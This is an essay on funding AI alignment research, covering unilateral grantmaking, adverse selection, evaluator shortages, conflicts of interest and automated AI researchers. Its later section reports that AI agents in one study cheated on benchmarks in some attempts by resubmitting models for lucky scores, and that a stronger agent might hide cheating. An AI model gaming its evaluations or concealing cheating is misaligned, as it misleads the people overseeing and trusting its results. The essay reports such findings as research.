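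People who favour bold funding mostly disagree about that ratio. A founder of the prediction market Manifold gave two invented examples, each with a hundred projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000 points, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing, so funding them all gains 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the rest are worth nothing, so funding them all loses 1,000. He thinks alignment looks more like the first, but nobody has the data to show it.

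Some historical evidence favors people who act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. The essay recommends arguing about specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone. A commenter replied that the rule matters more now because some new technologies could do irreversible damage.

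Giving everyone a veto would be no better because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, one person's mistake could then block a good project. If any of twenty reviewers can block a project, and each independently blocks a good one by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the group will block 64 per cent of good projects. Manifund lets each regrantor choose grants alone, but it reviews every grant and can veto any of them. Because only Manifund can block a grant, good projects face far fewer chances of a mistaken veto.

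### What other funders turned down

A cautious funder will also hesitate over a project that others have rejected. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund has described several such cases, with the details disguised. One academic proposed what looked like a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was routine there. Some donors, wanting to move faster than the fund, paid for projects they felt sure it would approve, but it had already rejected some of them. But the grantmaker's doubts about one applicant, whom another funder had backed apparently without the same checks, proved unfounded.

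How much adverse selection matters depends on whether anyone has read the proposals. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and established funders have time to read only 50 of the 100. They fund 70 per cent of the good proposals they read and 10 per cent of the bad ones.

| Unfunded proposals | Number | Good | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and rejected | 39 | 3 | 8% |
| Never read | 50 | 10 | 20% |

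A new donor who treats all 89 proposals alike will be too suspicious of the unread ones and too trusting of those that were read. Funders can easily ask an applicant which other funders have already considered the project and why they said no, but the grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund says other funders often don't think to ask.

An anonymous regrantor on Lightcone Commons argued in August 2026 that the fear of adverse selection does more harm than good. The regrantor expects to make mostly grants under $50,000, and says many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while prestigious ones that are easy to explain receive huge sums. The regrantor thinks funders who talk about adverse selection are mostly protecting their reputations. The argument is about strange projects, and the regrantor still avoids people who seem dishonest or manipulative.

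Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had a different impression. He agreed that his team had too few grantmakers, but when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. He wrote earlier than the regrantor, and he may have set a higher bar or looked at larger projects.

Some evidence suggests that good projects go unfunded for reasons unrelated to quality. Coefficient recommends projects to outside donors when its main donor is badly placed to fund them, for example because they involve politics. It estimates that these projects are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants it makes with its main donor's money. The estimate is Coefficient's own, and it isn't evidence about the small individual grants that the regrantor has in mind. For those, the Long-Term Future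 Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes projects that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for an independent researcher working on detecting deception. But the fund fictionalised the details, so outsiders can't check whether the rejected projects deserved money.

### Few evaluators, and close ties

Coefficient's technical safety team gave away over $140 million in 2025, up from $40 million the year before. Three people were investigating grants that November. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient recruitment post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

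Scott Alexander was puzzled by this, and replied that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators give away millions within a month or two. The author answered that some organisations were trying to depend less on Coefficient, some did not meet its standard for funding, and others were waiting for someone to assess them. New staff would also spend much of their time looking for gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them, which takes longer than judging applications.

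A shortage of evaluators favours methods that use little expert time per dollar granted, such as short applications, lotteries and large grants to proven teams. It also favours regranting, which brings in people with other jobs as part-time evaluators. But new evaluators may have similar backgrounds to the existing ones. When the recruitment post's author mentioned four people the team had hired early in their careers, a commenter noted that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. The former head of an AI policy group looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He had wanted money from some of these funders, but anyone can check his claim against public profiles.

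Personal ties are harder to avoid in alignment than in medicine, where an agency can usually find a qualified reviewer who has never met the applicant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors who gave Timaeus its first funding, had mentored its founder. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's review, counts the mentorship as an advantage because Hubinger knew things about the founder that other donors did not.

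A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund at first recused themselves over even small conflicts of interest, but found that this often left the decision to people who knew less. The grantmaker now always recuses themselves for a romantic partner, usually for a colleague or housemate, and often for a close friend. They only disclose weaker ties, and they try not to become too friendly with grantees. Double-blind review could help a little, but reviewers in a field this small can often guess who wrote a proposal.

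Many donors also have a financial interest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn has invested in some, and a commenter on an effective altruism forum says this is why he appoints other people to decide his grants. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it now wants such people to pay for part of their own budgets. That would bring in money and expertise, but employees might hesitate to fund research that could embarrass their employer or lower the value of their shares. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* uses this concern to argue for funders who are independent of the companies. Critics of Anthropic also expect its staff to prefer technical research to campaigns against building advanced AI.

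Lotteries have an advantage in alignment funding that isn't needed in medicine. Once a proposal has passed the screen, neither a friend on the panel nor a donor with shares in an AI company can affect its chances, but both can still influence the screen.

### When reviewers disagree about the problem

The August regrantor thinks interpretability research is mostly harmful to fund, with rare exceptions. The regrantor worries that researchers will learn enough to make models much more capable before they learn enough to make them safe. But Timaeus's first grants were for interpretability, and Manifund counts those grants among its greatest successes.

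A funder that chooses a voting rule for its reviewers may not realise that the rule also helps determine how much interpretability research it funds. Suppose 30 per cent of reviewers share the regrantor's view, and each proposal goes to three randomly chosen reviewers before a draw. If any one of them can remove a proposal as harmful, about 66 per cent of interpretability proposals will be removed before the draw. If removal takes two reviewers, the figure falls to about 22 per cent.

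Panels can do the same with their criteria. A rule that every project must produce tangible results within a year favours experiments over theory. The August regrantor would instead favour theory that aims at proofs about superintelligent systems and turn down general theories of machine learning with no clear route to such proofs. In regranting, the donor settles much of the dispute by choosing the regrantors.

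Other sciences also have rival schools, but they can usually agree on an experiment that would count against one side. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment researchers have to show what a system can't be made to do, even by people who are trying. When a model behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests, the failures in the other 0.1 per cent matter most. A sceptic may therefore have good reason to remain unconvinced by a favourable result.

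This favours dividing the budget openly among schools of thought, whether through separate panels, separate draws or regrantors the donor chose for their differing views. But one school may then pay for work that another thinks dangerous. The calculation with twenty judges can't settle such a case, because it assumes that each project has a fixed true value and that judges disagree only through random error. Twenty judges from one school may all make the same mistake, and a second signatory from that school won't catch it.

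### When AI systems do the research

Grants for speculative science have mostly paid for people's time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the same work. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried them and shared the results.

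Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agents had achieved:

*(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so they had to improve on every benchmark. Their best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

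Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had only one attempt each and could not learn from the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. But they also had the agents start 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

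The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, so five agents cost $960 for 48 hours. One researcher's eight hours of work cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. The agents also needed processors to train the models. If five processors cost $3 an hour each, the whole search would cost about $1,700. A $50,000 grant could then pay for about 30 such searches, or for eight months of one person's work at the rate Manifund's regrantor paid Rob Long.

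For problems like these, computing credits can replace much of a salary, and a small grant to someone who plans to try a few training methods by hand now looks like poor value. Credits would also make seed grants much faster, since a funder could see the first results within days. But somebody still has to check the agents' work. A monitor caught them cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tries harder to win might hide its cheating better.

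The agents could work on these failures only because people had already built ways to measure them. Training against a single benchmark produced no general improvement, so the agents needed several good benchmarks for each failure. A grant to someone who discovers a new failure, or builds a realistic test for one, may therefore be worth more than before, because agents can then search for a fix at little cost. People are also still needed to work on theory and to decide whether test results give good reason to trust a system.

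Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect automation to make that last judgment harder. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten papers that agree may be little better evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues list dividing resources among research directions as another task that is hard to check, and they think human researchers may eventually act like a funding body judging the results of a grant. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, a coauthor of the paper, is himself counting on automation.

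If they are right, cheaper research will make the shortage of evaluators worse. A funder that saves on salaries may have to spend some of the savings on people who can tell whether the results are meaningful, since Bowkis and colleagues doubt that ordinary human feedback can train agents to judge this reliably. The *TASTE* study also found that AI models are not yet good enough to choose between proposals.

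### Which findings carry over

Findings about how people apply for money and judge each other's ideas probably carry over to alignment. Alignment researchers also disagree about which proposals are best, and they too can waste weeks on long application forms. Alignment grantees who hope for another grant have the same incentive as other scientists to tell a funder that its money mattered. Funders in any field need to follow rejected applicants if they want to know what their grants added.

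The arguments for tolerating failure and for letting one enthusiast overrule a panel may apply less well to alignment, because they usually assume that a failed project wastes only the grant money. Fast Grants could make its first decisions within 48 hours partly because all its applicants were trying to end the same pandemic. The studies that favour small grants followed professors who already had salaries and laboratories, which many independent alignment researchers lack. Those studies also counted publications, which AI systems can now help people produce easily. Funding people for years may also take longer to produce results than many alignment funders think they have.

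Other questions appear to be untested in alignment. No funder has chosen among alignment proposals by lottery or compared regrantors with a panel judging the same applicants. Researchers haven't measured whether several years of secure pay lead people in the field to choose bolder problems. Nor does any funder seem to have tracked how often its safety grants sped up AI capabilities, although the argument about lone judges depends on that number. The choice between salaries and computing would be easier to test. A funder could take applicants with similar projects, randomly give half of them more pay and the other half an equal sum in computing credits, and have judges assess the results without knowing who got which.
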